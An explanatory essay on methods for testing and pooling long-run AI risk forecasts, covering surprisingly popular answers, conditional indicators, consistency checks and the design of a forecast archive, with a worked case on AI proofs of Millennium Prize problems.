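Karger and colleagues' 2022 proposal would pair every long-run question with a reciprocal one. If organisers did the same for questions that resolve after one, two and five years, they could measure how quickly reciprocal forecasts lose accuracy as the horizon grows. This would give some basis for guessing how accurate such forecasts are at longer horizons, which the experiment on June's oil price can't provide.

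### Answers that are more popular than people expect

Another approach is to ask people both what they think the answer is and how they think others will answer. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes choosing the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that gets more votes than people predicted.

Their main example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes because they know it is a large historic city. A minority know that the capital is Harrisburg and that most people will get the question wrong.

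Suppose everyone knows that 60% of people will say yes if the true answer is no, and 90% if it is yes. At first both answers seem equally likely, and people treat their own hunch as evidence. By Bayes' rule, someone whose hunch is yes gives yes a 60% chance and so predicts that 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 60% = 78% will say yes. Someone whose hunch is no gives yes a 20% chance and predicts 66%. If the true answer is no, 60% of people say yes, but the average prediction is 0.6 × 78% + 0.4 × 66% = 73%. Fewer people said yes than predicted, so the method correctly chooses no.

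People's confidence in their own answers can't replace their predictions of other people's answers. Prelec and colleagues construct two questions with identical votes and confidence levels but opposite correct answers, so no rule that uses only votes and confidence can get both right.

In tests on 490 items about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and artwork prices, the method made 21% fewer errors than a majority vote. On the 290 items where respondents were also asked for their confidence, it made 24% fewer errors than confidence-weighted voting. The gain over a majority vote was much larger on state capitals (48%) than on general knowledge (14%).

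Judgments of art prices are the most similar to risk estimates. Expensive works are rare, so people who see an unfamiliar one tend to guess low. For a work worth $100,000, a typical art professional had a 30% chance of pricing it above $30,000, but a majority of the professionals did so only 10% of the time. A majority vote counts the same base rate once for every voter. The surprisingly popular method corrected for this by accepting the higher price even when only about 25% of people chose it.

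Forecasters who all start from the same low base rate for catastrophes could have the same problem. An analyst could ask them whether the risk from AI is above 1%, and what share of the others will say yes. The method works on state capitals because some people know the answer, but nobody knows whether AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100. Prelec and colleagues accept that the answer best supported by the evidence may be wrong, and suggest asking what is likely "given current evidence". Their test items all had known answers, so their results show that the method can find knowledge a minority already has, but not that it can improve forecasts.

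People's predictions about others may also be biased. In the 2022 tournament, for example, the most worried participants overestimated others' concern. Such overestimates would make "above 1%" look less popular than predicted, unless the less worried participants underestimated the level of concern by enough to offset them. The result would then depend partly on how well each group understood the other.

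The related Bayesian truth serum uses the same two answers to pay people. It rewards accurate predictions of the vote, and scores each answer by the logarithm of the ratio of its actual share to its predicted share. In the Philadelphia example, a "no" earns about ln(0.40/0.27) = 0.4, while a "yes" earns about ln(0.60/0.73) = −0.2. In theory, people earn most by answering honestly, though their honest answers about AI can still be wrong. Karger and colleagues cite a 2017 study in which the method made answers to online surveys more honest.

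### Indicators that would change people's minds

A third approach is to find near-term events that would change a forecaster's long-run estimate. If one of these events happens, the forecaster should move to the estimate they gave in advance for that case.

McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, measure how useful such an indicator would be. The average change in a consistent forecaster's probability is always zero, because the possible increases and decreases cancel out. They therefore measure the size of the changes with

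VOI = P(c) × D(P(U|c), P(U)) + P(not c) × D(P(U|not c), P(U)),

where U is the long-run event, c is the indicator and VOI stands for value of information. D(q, p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) measures the distance between a new probability q and an old probability p. The most that any indicator could be worth is −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p), the value of learning for certain whether U will happen.

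Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of extinction from AI at 2%. An indicator has a 10% chance of occurring, and the forecaster would move to 11% if it did and to 1% if it did not. These numbers are consistent, since 0.1 × 11% + 0.9 × 1% = 2%. The indicator is worth 0.0130, or 13% of the maximum of 0.0980. If its occurrence raised the forecast only to 3%, it would be worth 0.26% of the maximum.

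McCaslin and colleagues, at the Forecasting Research Institute, interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about events that would greatly change their estimates of the risk of AI causing human extinction by 2100. They turned the answers into 75 questions. Eight skilled forecasters then estimated the probability of each event and how it would change their estimate of the risk. The researchers compared 13 of the new questions with ten of the most popular AI questions on forecasting platforms.

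| Question | Average share of maximum value |
|---|---|
| AI causes large-scale deaths and the response is ineffective, by 2050 | 6.34% |
| AI systems take away basic rights or freedoms on a large scale, by 2030 | 3.55% |
| Revenue from deep learning, by 2030 | 1.68% |
| Best of the popular platform questions (OpenAI solves superintelligence alignment) | 0.28% |

Nine of the 13 new questions scored higher than all ten popular ones. Those that resolve by 2030 were on average nine times as informative (p = 0.025), but the best of them would remove less than 4% of the forecasters' uncertainty. That question could resolve yes if AI systems in some country cut off internet access for more than 10% of people for at least three months, or froze the assets of at least 1% of the population for over a year. If nothing like that happens by 2030, the forecasters expect to have learned little.

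The results depend on who rates the questions. The eight raters were relatively sceptical of AI risk, while most of the experts put the risk of extinction above 10%. Both groups valued questions about concrete harms, but the experts also valued questions about whether developers had managed to align advanced AI with human intentions. An archive that used only the questions the raters valued most might omit the evidence most likely to change the experts' minds.

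McCaslin and colleagues also measure how much an indicator is expected to reduce disagreement between two people. The result can be negative, for example if an event would make a worried person more worried and reassure a sceptic. An indicator that reduces disagreement is more useful for deciding between two groups' estimates than one that moves both groups up or down together.

Karger and colleagues' 2022 proposal uses another measure, the evidence ratio, which is the gap between a group's average forecasts with and without the indicator, divided by the average standard deviation of individual forecasts in the two cases. If forecasts average 12% with the indicator and 2% without it, and the standard deviations are 5 and 3 points, the ratio is 10/4 = 2.5. A high ratio means that the group expects the indicator to matter and agrees about its effect, though the whole group could be mistaken.

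### When people do not update as they said they would

All these measures rely on what people say they would believe later. Suppose the forecaster who said they would move from 2% to 11% moves only to 3% when the indicator happens. If that smaller change is the real one, the indicator was worth about a fiftieth of what the earlier answers implied. An analyst who had automatically updated the combined estimate using the 11% figure would have made it far too high, judged by what the forecaster now believes.

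One possible reason is that the first answer was careless, since McCaslin and colleagues collected some of their conditional estimates in under a minute each. Other news may also have lowered the risk in the meantime, or the forecaster may be reluctant to accept unwelcome evidence. To help distinguish these explanations, researchers could ask for the conditional estimate again shortly before the indicator resolves. If the forecaster still says 11% the week before and then moves to 3% once it resolves, other news is an unlikely explanation.

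The surveys on biological risk suggest that this problem may already have occurred. The experts' conditional answers implied that their median estimate of epidemic risk should rise from 0.3% to 1.5% once AI matched the virologists. In a later survey, the median for a similar risk was still 0.3% before participants saw the results of the laboratory trial. The surveys had different participants, so this doesn't prove that anyone failed to update. Researchers would need to ask the same people again to check that.

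McCaslin and colleagues suggest checking, starting in 2030, whether forecasters update as they expected to. The public can also contribute to such a record through Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), a question series in which participants estimate the probability of extinction, the probability of each of four indicators, and the probability of extinction conditional on each indicator.

A forecaster who updates exactly as promised is consistent, but may still be wrong about extinction. Testing whether conditional forecasts are accurate requires seeing what happens both with and without the condition, which is impossible for most real events. According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game, to make such tests possible. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and play it again many times. In an earlier test by the Institute, around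 late 2025, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. This is a reason to be cautious about simulated experts, because their estimates for risk models are largely conditional.

### Testing one step of a risk estimate

Controlled trials like those Jackson and colleagues suggest can test accuracy directly, though only for one step of a risk estimate. For the laboratory trial with novices, the median forecasts implied that adding language models to internet access would multiply the success rate by 2.25, but the measured factor was 0.79. In a risk model that multiplies its stages together, replacing the forecast factor with this single result would cut the estimated risk by about 65%.

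Few people in either group finished, so the trial measures the ratio only roughly and doesn't show that AI made novices perform worse. Analysts would need to repeat such trials with newer models and collect forecasts before each one. After 10 or 20 trials, they could start comparing pooling rules on these forecasts, as others have done with geopolitical questions.

### Checking that estimates are consistent

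Analysts can check whether risk judgments are consistent without knowing any outcomes. The chance of extinction by 2050 can't exceed the chance by 2100, and a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of people must be at least as likely as extinction. Conditional estimates allow a stricter test, because the overall risk, P(U), must be at least P(A) × P(U|A) for any condition A.

In the survey after the 2022 tournament, for example, the superforecasters' median probability of extinction was 0.225% overall and 1% if artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrived by 2070. Someone who held both views could consistently give AGI by 2070 at most a 22.5% chance. For the experts' medians of 2% and 6%, the limit is 33%. Anyone who gave either pair of answers and also thought AGI by 2070 more likely than not would have to change at least one of the three estimates. This check requires each person's own answers,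 because a group's medians can be inconsistent even when every member is consistent.

Another test is to ask for the same probability in different forms and check whether the answers agree. The public's estimates of extinction risk were vastly lower when given as odds than as percentages. When answers are that inconsistent, the choice between a mean and a median is a minor problem.

Researchers can also test how forecasts change over time. For a consistent forecaster whose probability goes from p₀ to p₁ and so on up to pₙ, the expected value of

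(p₁ − p₀)² + (p₂ − p₁)² + … + (pₙ − pₙ₋₁)²

equals the expected fall in p(1 − p) between the first forecast and the last. Someone who goes from 2% to 10% and back to 2% has a total of 2 × 0.08² = 0.0128, but p(1 − p) has not fallen at all. One such swing proves nothing, since alarming news can turn out to be false. If the total is well above the fall in p(1 − p) on average, over many people and separate risks, the forecasters are probably overreacting to news. If it is well below, they are probably reacting too little.

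A forecaster who says 0.001% every month, and gives matching answers to all related questions, can pass all of these consistency tests and still be badly wrong. Inconsistent answers are a good reason to ask people to reconsider, or to give less weight to those who answered carelessly. But giving the most weight to the most consistent people, without evidence that they are also more accurate, would favour those who never change their minds.

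## What an archive of AI forecasts would need to contain

Analysts could test pooling rules on the Delft panels and the geopolitical tournaments because the organisers had kept each person's forecasts along with the outcomes. Many estimates of AI risk are recorded only as a group's median. An archive of AI forecasts needs about ten kinds of information to allow the same tests, and each guards against a particular error.

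### The question and its outcome

The archive should store the exact text of every version of each question, with its date. LEAP's question about the best score on FrontierMath, for example, covers only the first three tiers of problems. If Epoch AI changes those problems, Murphy and colleagues plan to have someone run new AI systems on the set as it stood in April 2025. Without a version date, an analyst could score a forecast about one set of problems against results from another.

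Murphy and colleagues also excluded a question about AI tutoring in schools from their analysis because participants had substantially misinterpreted it. An archive should keep such questions and mark them as excluded, so others can check whether the organisers dropped them for good reasons.

Each record should say who wrote the question and how the organisers selected it. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write 14,073 questions, mostly inspired by news articles, and kept 1,499. They had planned to discard questions as trivial if a simple AI forecaster gave a probability below 2% or above 98%, but kept them because there were so few. Discarding them would have removed the questions an analyst needs to test forecasts of rare events.

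The next field is the resolution source (the person or body that decides the answer), with a saved copy of the evidence. Bosse and colleagues also used AI agents to resolve their questions, and an expert who checked 100 of the answers found two that were reversed and two more on questions that the agents should have annulled. A 2% error rate matters little for questions with probabilities near 50%, but it can ruin a test on rare events. If a resolver reverses 2% of answers at random, events that happen 1% of the time will appear to happen about 3% of the time (0.98 × 1% + 0.02 × 99%).

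For each outcome, the archive needs one dated entry for what people knew when the question closed and another for what they established later. Analysts can use the later entry to correct scores after a late discovery such as the Medicare breach. They still need the earlier entry to test how performance weights would have worked in July, because that test can use only what people knew then.

The archive should keep annulled questions, along with their forecasts and the reason for annulment. Bosse and colleagues estimate that about 4% of their own questions need annulling, compared with a historical rate of about 8% on Metaculus. One of their questions lost its data source when a US government shutdown halted data collection, which is unlikely to bias a comparison of forecasters. An annulment is more worrying when a company has stopped publishing a risk rating, as OpenAI did for persuasion,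 because companies may be more likely to stop when the rating would have been bad.

### The forecasts and the people who made them

An archive should hold every individual forecast with the time it was made. Dean and Lifland (2025), in *AI 2025 Forecasts*, note that forecasts in AI Digest's survey from before and after OpenAI announced o3 can be compared, which requires a date for each answer.

For forecasts of quantities, the archive should keep as much of each person's distribution as possible. LEAP usually collects the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, which provide little information about the extremes. Suppose someone gives 40, 50 and 60. A normal distribution through those points gives a 0.04% chance of a result above 100, but a Cauchy distribution, which has heavier tails, fits the same points and gives a 6% chance. A survey about extreme outcomes should therefore also collect the 1st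 and 99th percentiles.

Each forecaster needs an anonymous code that stays the same for years. An analyst can then check whether the panellists who were right about revenue gave higher or lower estimates when the Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP about AI-caused catastrophes. If the codes changed with each wave, the analyst could compare only the group medians.

When organisers repeat a question, as the Forecasting Research Institute did in LEAP's eighth wave, a stable code for each panellist also lets readers check whether the median moved because panellists changed their minds or because the panel's membership changed. If three panellists put a risk at 1%, 2% and 10% and the first leaves, the median rises from 2% to 6% although nobody has changed their mind.

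The archive should describe each forecaster's expertise and how the organisers rewarded accuracy. It should also keep all the information the organisers showed forecasters, including any mistakes. In LEAP's question about employment, the table for blue-collar jobs gave a 2024 total of 4,530,000 instead of about 4,178,000. The growth rate printed below it, 2.67%, was correct, but anyone who calculated the rate from the totals would have got 11.3%. Murphy and colleagues reproduce the wrong total in their report and add a correction, so readers can see a possible reason for a strangely high forecast.

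For AI forecasters, the equivalent details are the exact model version, its training cut-off (the date its training data ends), the prompt and the tools it could use. Bosse and colleagues had AI agents research each question in October 2025 and saved the results so that they could give later models the same evidence. Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released near the end of the year, got the best Brier score, 0.134. All the questions concerned events due by 31 December 2025, so the answers might be in the training data of any model trained on text from 2026. Recording the training cut-off lets an analyst exclude such models.

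The last field is a simple baseline, calculated when the question opens, because analysts who choose a baseline after seeing the outcomes can make any forecaster look good or bad. For example, about 30% of yes-or-no questions on Metaculus resolve yes. A forecast of 30% on every one of Bosse and colleagues' questions would have scored 0.207, and Gemini 3 Pro's forecasts did much better.

### One record: AI and the Millennium Prize problems

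In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute named seven unsolved math problems and offered $1 million for each solution. Before 2026, mathematicians had solved only one, the Poincaré conjecture. LEAP's second wave included a question about AI and the other six. The table compares that question with a survey of AI researchers that Todd cites as evidence that almost nobody predicted AI's progress in mathematics.

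| Field | LEAP's experts | Survey of AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 2025 | December 2024 |
| Respondents | Computer scientists, economists, industry and policy specialists | More than 1,000 researchers who had published at top conferences |
| Event | AI solves, or substantially assists in solving, a Millennium Prize problem | AI solves an unsolved maths problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem |
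| Median forecast | 10% by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030, 60% by 2040 | About 2054 |

A straight line between the LEAP experts' figures for 2030 and 2040 reaches 50% in mid-2038, about 16 years before the researchers' date. The two groups forecast slightly different events, because LEAP's question also covers human solutions with substantial help from AI. AI systems also reached gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad between the two surveys.

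The researchers' date also depends on how the analysts processed the answers. In earlier rounds of the survey, each respondent gave three year-probability pairs for a milestone. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that analysts then had to fit a curve to each person's answers and combine the curves, and that both steps require judgment. Trying another method requires the individual answers.

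The LEAP medians also don't show how widely the experts disagreed. The middle half of their forecasts ranged from 10% to 50% for 2030 and from 30% to 81% for 2040.

A baseline would have been useful here. One solution in 25 years suggests a rate of 0.04 a year, which gives about a 9% chance of at least one more solution by the end of 2027, 19% by 2030 and 46% by 2040. The experts' first two medians were almost the same as this baseline, which counts solutions by anyone and ignores AI.

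### When was a problem solved?

Murphy and colleagues asked LEAP's panellists whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, or "substantially assist" people who did, by the end of 2027, 2030 and 2040. The answer is yes only if the Clay Mathematics Institute credibly reports that AI has found a solution, or that people have found one and testify that AI helped substantially. Help counts as substantial if at least three of five specialists on a panel agree that the AI's part was original, important and unlikely to have been possible without AI.

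The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Rules for the Millennium Prize Problems*, adopted in 2018, set three conditions before the Institute will consider a solution. The solution must appear in a qualifying publication (in most cases, a respected refereed journal), at least two years must pass, and mathematicians around the world must generally accept it.

AI produced solutions to two of the problems in autumn 2026. Both solutions came with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

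| Definition | Navier–Stokes problem | Riemann hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Solved (public announcement) | 8 September 2026 | 20 November 2026 |
| Proof checked | 6 September 2026 | 21 November 2026 |
| Prize awarded | After September 2028 | After November 2028 |

The Navier–Stokes dates come from OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), which also reports that OpenAI's agents found the proof on 5 September. A question that closed on 7 September would therefore have resolved no, even though the company already had a checked proof. The check date for the Riemann hypothesis is the day two organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library endorsed the proof, as reported in MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026).

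After a computer checks a proof, people only need to confirm that the statement in Lean is equivalent to the problem mathematicians set out to solve, as Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains. An archive should record who confirmed this and when.

The prize dates are the earliest possible, and the actual dates will probably be later. Neither announcement was a qualifying publication, so neither started the two-year waiting period. Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician who worked with the company's AI on the Riemann hypothesis, posted the proof on his own website as code instead of a research paper, according to TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026). OpenAI has said it does not intend to claim the prize.

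The Clay Mathematics Institute published a *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) about the Riemann proof on 4 December. AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic but withholds $1 million* (2026) reports that mathematicians must also understand and broadly accept the proof before the Institute will award the prize. The Institute awarded the prize for the Poincaré conjecture more than seven years after publication. The same delay from autumn 2026 would put the Riemann prize in late 2033, so even LEAP's 2030 question could resolve no.

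Dan Mayland, a professional superforecaster who helped write the LEAP report, noticed the two-year rule. He says in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* that he gave only a 2% chance for 2027 because of it, though he gave 40% for 2030. Todd gave 7% for 2027 and now calls that estimate "woefully off". The table shows how the 2027 forecasts would score under two definitions.

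| Forecast for the end of 2027 | Brier score if a checked proof is enough | Brier score if the prize is necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Median expert, 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| Todd, 7% | 0.86 | 0.005 |
| Mayland, 2% | 0.96 | 0.0004 |

Mayland has the worst score under one definition and the best under the other. LEAP's criteria are closer to the second definition, though the Institute might report a solution before it awards a prize. If the question resolves no, performance weighting would reward careful reading of the prize rules as well as understanding of AI. An analyst could separate those skills by scoring the forecasts under both definitions, but only if the archive records each date in its own field.

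Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) uses a stricter definition, requiring AI to work independently and its proof to appear in a peer-reviewed journal. Seventeen forecasters gave a median date of December 2035. It is debatable whether AI worked independently on the Navier–Stokes proof, because OpenAI's staff moved agents between problems and passed useful ideas from one group to another. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) notes that the paper acknowledges mathematicians and AI models working together.

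News reports would have been a risky source for resolving forecasts. In August 2026, Howlett had to explain in *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* that Claude had made progress on a related problem but had not proved the Riemann hypothesis. On 1 September, OpenAI heard rumours that two Millennium Prize problems had been solved, but these turned out to concern work on a different set of fluid equations.

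Official sources also have drawbacks. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022) allows the Institute to change or reinterpret its rules at its sole discretion and to make decisions without explaining them, and its deliberations normally stay secret for 50 years. Because the rules can change, the archive should save the version that applied when people made their forecasts.

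### Splitting the data by time, topic and forecaster

An analyst with these fields can test a pooling rule in several ways by holding back different data. The short note *Validation and Expert Judgement* says that the best way to split calibration questions is unknown and that finding it should be a high research priority. For AI forecasts, three splits are especially useful because they expose different errors.

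In a split by time, the analyst fits the rule on questions that resolved before a chosen date and tests it on questions that opened afterwards. This exposes corrections that worked only under past conditions, such as an adjustment for the errors of 2025 that fails in 2026. The analyst should leave out questions that were open on the chosen date, because the same news could affect both their outcomes and those of the test questions. Weights must also depend only on answers available at the time, so an analyst setting weights in January 2027 could not use the Millennium Prize question if its answer depended on the prize.

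A split by topic puts all the questions on a subject into the same set, either training or test. Bosse and colleagues used text similarity to sort their 1,499 questions into 12 topics. One topic, diplomacy over the war in Gaza, had 121 questions. A random split with 80% for training would put about 97 of these in the training set and 24 in the test set, so someone who had correctly judged the course of that war would look skilled in both. Holding back the whole topic shows whether the skill carries over to other subjects.

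Text similarity can miss common causes. Questions about a programming test, a mathematics test and a company's revenue look different, but one new AI model could determine the answers to all three. Question writers should therefore also label the developments that each answer is likely to depend on, before anyone knows the outcomes.

In a split by forecaster, the analyst fits the rule on one group of people and tests it on another, which exposes settings that suit only one group. The best extremising factor was 1.32 for superforecasters who worked in teams but 1.72 for those who worked mostly alone, so a factor fitted to an archive of only one group would have suited the other poorly. For AI systems, the analyst should hold back all the models from one company, since they probably share errors.

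The third split can test a formula that sets weights from traits such as expertise or a score on a forecasting test, but not weights based on a person's own record, because the training data contains nothing from the people held back.

Splitting by both time and topic gives a harder test but leaves fewer questions for each test. Suppose an archive has 1,800 questions spread evenly over ten topics, and the analyst tests only on the last third of the period. That leaves 600 questions, or 60 per topic. Holding back each topic in turn brings the total back to 600, but the ten results are not independent because the rule is fitted on overlapping data each time.

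### How many questions the archive needs

The number of questions needed to compare two rules depends on d, the true difference between their average Brier scores, and s, the standard deviation of the difference from question to question. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number is roughly

n = (2.8 × s/d)².

The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the significance level, and 0.84, for the 80% chance. If s is 0.15, which is plausible for two rules that often disagree, the formula gives the following numbers.

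| True gap in Brier score | Independent questions needed |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 71 |
| 0.02 | 441 |
| 0.01 | about 1,800 |
| 0.005 | about 7,100 |

Halving the gap quadruples the number of questions needed. LEAP asks five or six questions a month, so it would need about 27 years to reach 1,800, counting each question once. Bosse and colleagues' AI agents wrote 1,499 questions in six days, all due to resolve within about three months. Their expert needed 13 minutes to check each answer, so checking 1,800 by hand would take 390 hours. But questions written this way mostly concern current news, and few resemble estimates of AI risk.

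The formula assumes that the questions are independent. If they come in clusters of m questions, and the differences between the two rules' scores have a correlation of ρ within a cluster, the analyst must multiply n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With ten questions per cluster and a correlation of 0.3, this factor is 3.7, which raises the total from 1,800 to about 6,500. If each cluster is a topic of 125 questions, roughly the average in Bosse and colleagues' set, even a correlation of 0.01 more than doubles the number needed.

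Rare events call for a different calculation. Suppose one rule always says 1%, another always says 3%, and the true rate is 3%. Each question adds, on average,

0.03 × ln(0.03/0.01) + 0.97 × ln(0.97/0.99) = 0.0132

to the logarithm of the odds in favour of the second rule. Odds of 20 to 1 have a logarithm of 3.00, so reaching them takes about 3.00/0.0132, or roughly 230 questions.

This is an average, and the actual result depends heavily on luck. A true rate of 3% would produce about seven events in 230 questions, but the chance of four or fewer is nearly one in five, and that result would slightly favour the wrong rule. The analyst would need about 500 questions to have an 80% chance of reaching odds of 20 to 1. Separating 0.1% from 0.3% takes about ten times as many questions as separating 1% from 3%.

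Nobody can collect 500 independent outcomes for human extinction, but an archive could include that many outcomes for smaller harms, for example by asking whether AI will cause a specified type of serious accident in each of many countries or industries. These outcomes would still not be fully independent, because a fault in one widely used model could cause accidents in many places at once.

### What existing datasets release

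None of the main forecasting datasets was designed for this purpose, and what they offer outsiders varies a good deal.

| Dataset | Question text | Forecasts | Information on forecasters | Outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delft expert panels | Missing for some older studies | Each expert's percentiles | Separate answers for each expert in a panel | Mostly for calibration questions only |
| Good Judgment Project | Yes | Each person's probabilities | A record for each person across questions | Yes |
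| Metaculus question pages | Yes, with authors and dates | Combined forecast and its spread | Number of forecasters | Yes, unless annulled |
| LEAP report | Yes, with the background information shown | Percentiles of each group's answers | Type of expert or other group | Few so far |
| ForecastBench | Yes | Each AI system's probabilities | Name of the system | Yes, as questions resolve |

The Delft and Good Judgment data let outsiders test almost any way of weighting individuals, though on subjects other than AI. ForecastBench lets them do the same for AI systems, but its questions are mostly short-run. The LEAP report has the most relevant questions and describes them in the most detail, but its group percentiles aren't enough to test performance weights.

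A Metaculus page can show that the choice of aggregation rule matters without providing the data needed to test the rules. In *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems*, users clearthis and Caracoa asked whether this would happen before July 2025. The median of 73 forecasts was 1% and the mean was 2.8%. Testing rules that weight forecasters by past performance would require the individual forecasts, which researchers have obtained from Metaculus for other studies.

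### Privacy and access

Replacing names with codes gives forecasters only limited protection. LEAP recruits prominent experts, and some of the written reasons in its report reveal the forecaster's profession, such as roboticist or mathematician. A profession, a type of employer and a few distinctive opinions could together identify someone.

Readers may also be able to identify forecasters from their forecasts. Todd has published several of his LEAP forecasts, including 32% for FrontierMath in 2026, 97% for FrontierMath in 2030 and 7% for the Millennium Prize question. If the Institute released every individual answer with a stable code for each forecaster, a reader could look for the record with those numbers and see Todd's other answers. An employee of an AI company might give a lower probability of catastrophe if colleagues could find it this way.

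Rounding the answers would make the people who gave them harder to identify, but rounding to the nearest percentage point would turn both 0.0001% and 0.4% into zero. Rounding the log-odds instead would preserve the difference between very small probabilities.

Some questions are sensitive regardless of who answers them. For example, experts helping to model a cyberattack or a biological attack estimate which stages are hardest and how much AI would help with each. Publishing their full reasoning could help an attacker choose a method. But leaving such questions out of the archive would remove some of the forecasts that regulators most need to check.

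Jackson and colleagues recommend tiered disclosure and independent evaluation for models of AI risk, and the same approach would suit an archive of forecasts. It could have three levels of access:

1. Anyone could see the question texts, group results, baselines and outcomes, except for sensitive questions.
2. Approved researchers could use individual forecasts with stable codes, after agreeing not to identify anyone.
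3. A small independent team would hold the sensitive questions, the written reasons and the list that links codes to names. Other researchers could send the team their analysis code and receive only the results.

Under this arrangement, the team at the third level can't credibly check its own work, so a second group should be able to repeat its calculations. The archive also needs an owner that will still exist when the questions resolve. A company that makes AI systems would be a poor choice, since the archive would hold forecasts about the company's products.

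Some of the data should stay private for a while even if it isn't sensitive. AI developers may train new models on any questions the archive publishes, which would make those questions useless for testing the models. The archive could withhold a random selection of questions and publish a digital fingerprint of the file that contains them, a short code that changes if anybody edits the file. When the archive later releases the questions, readers can use the fingerprint to check that nobody has changed them.

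### Registering the analysis in advance

Researchers should register their planned analysis before they get the outcomes. Analysts who try many aggregation rules and report the best one exaggerate its advantage, and a large archive gives them more rules and groups of questions to choose from.

A registered plan should specify the pooling rules, the score, the main comparison and the smallest difference worth detecting. It should also specify how researchers will group related questions and handle missing forecasts, annulled questions and outcomes that change after closing. If the plan includes performance weights, it should give the formula and the minimum number of resolved questions each forecaster needs. Researchers could still explore the data in other ways if they label those results separately and test them on later questions.

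Some of these choices are urgent. The first closing date for LEAP's question about the Millennium Prize problems is 31 December 2027. Researchers already know that a checked proof exists and that the prize can't be awarded by then, so they can no longer register a definition for 2027 without knowing which forecasts it will favour. If the answer for 2030 depends on the prize, it is still open, because a journal could publish either proof by the end of 2028 and mathematicians could accept it within the next two years.
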